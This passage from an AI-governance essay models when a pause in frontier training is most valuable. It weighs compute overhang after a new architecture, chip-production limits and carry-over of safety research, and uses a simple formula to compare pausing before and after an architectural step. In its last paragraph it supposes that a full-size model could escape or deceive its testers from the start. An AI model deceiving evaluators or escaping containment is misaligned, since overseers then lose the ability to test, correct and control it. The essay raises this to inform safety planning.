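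A new architecture makes the problem harder. In the illustrative model, researchers have a 22% chance of finding one in any given year. If they found one during a pause that stopped only large training runs, the first full-scale run afterwards would have about 100 times as much effective compute as the last one before the pause, equivalent to 1.9 years of progress.

Critics add that limits on computing power might speed up the search for better designs, because a company that can't build a bigger model has more reason to look for a more efficient one. This seems likely if the limit applies only to the largest training runs, since small experiments can continue. The argument is less convincing if the limit also covers experiments. By Cotra's formula, halving the computing power for experiments slows discovery by 29%, and a company would have to double its research labour to compensate.

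Limits on chip production address the overhang more directly. With no growth in data centres, the 100-fold jump in the example falls to 27-fold, and the world has fewer chips on which others could copy the new design. Such limits might also prevent a less obvious danger, which arises if companies build huge data centres that prove unprofitable. They might then sell them cheaply to owners with little interest in frontier AI or its risks. A more efficient architecture could later make those data centres extremely powerful when nobody is prepared for it.

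Chip limits can't remove the part of a jump that comes from ideas. They would also do little against an AI like the one Byrnes describes, which runs on a few chips that already exist.

### The best point in the cycle

Suppose governments and companies can agree on only one six-month pause, and safety research continues throughout. If they pause before a step, researchers will be studying the old design. If 30% of that work applies to the new design, as assumed for the research portfolio, the six months would be worth 1.8 months of work on the new design. If the pause instead starts once small versions of the new design work, but before anyone trains it at full scale, all six months of research applies to it.

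The later pause is more valuable but easier to miss. If people have a probability q of recognising the step and starting the pause in time, it is worth 6q months on average. The earlier pause is worth 6c months, where c is the share of safety work that carries over. Waiting is better if q is larger than c. For example, if 30% of the work carries over, q must be above 30%, and if 80% carries over, it must be above 80%.

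In this comparison, a missed step counts as a wasted opportunity. If missing a step could be catastrophic, the case for pausing early, as Lifland and Westover recommend, is stronger. Secrecy is another reason to pause early, because outsiders may hear of a new design too late.

The company that makes the discovery risks least by pausing just after a step, when its lead should be largest. Amodei observes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a leader that paused for six months at most other times could be overtaken. Government enforcement would matter most if the lead after a step turned out to be short.

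The pause has to cover research use of early versions of the new design, as well as the large training run. If researchers use those versions to find the design's successor, the next interval starts to shrink during the pause. Growth in data centres would also have to slow to limit the jump afterwards. The pause is worth little if nobody uses the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that pacing should be predictable and verifiable, and that companies need to use the extra time for serious preventative controls.

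All this assumes that small versions reveal most of what researchers need to know. If important dangers appear only at full scale, part of the pause should come after training, while the model is isolated and before anyone uses it for AI research. But pausing then would be too late if the full-size model could escape or deceive its testers from the start.
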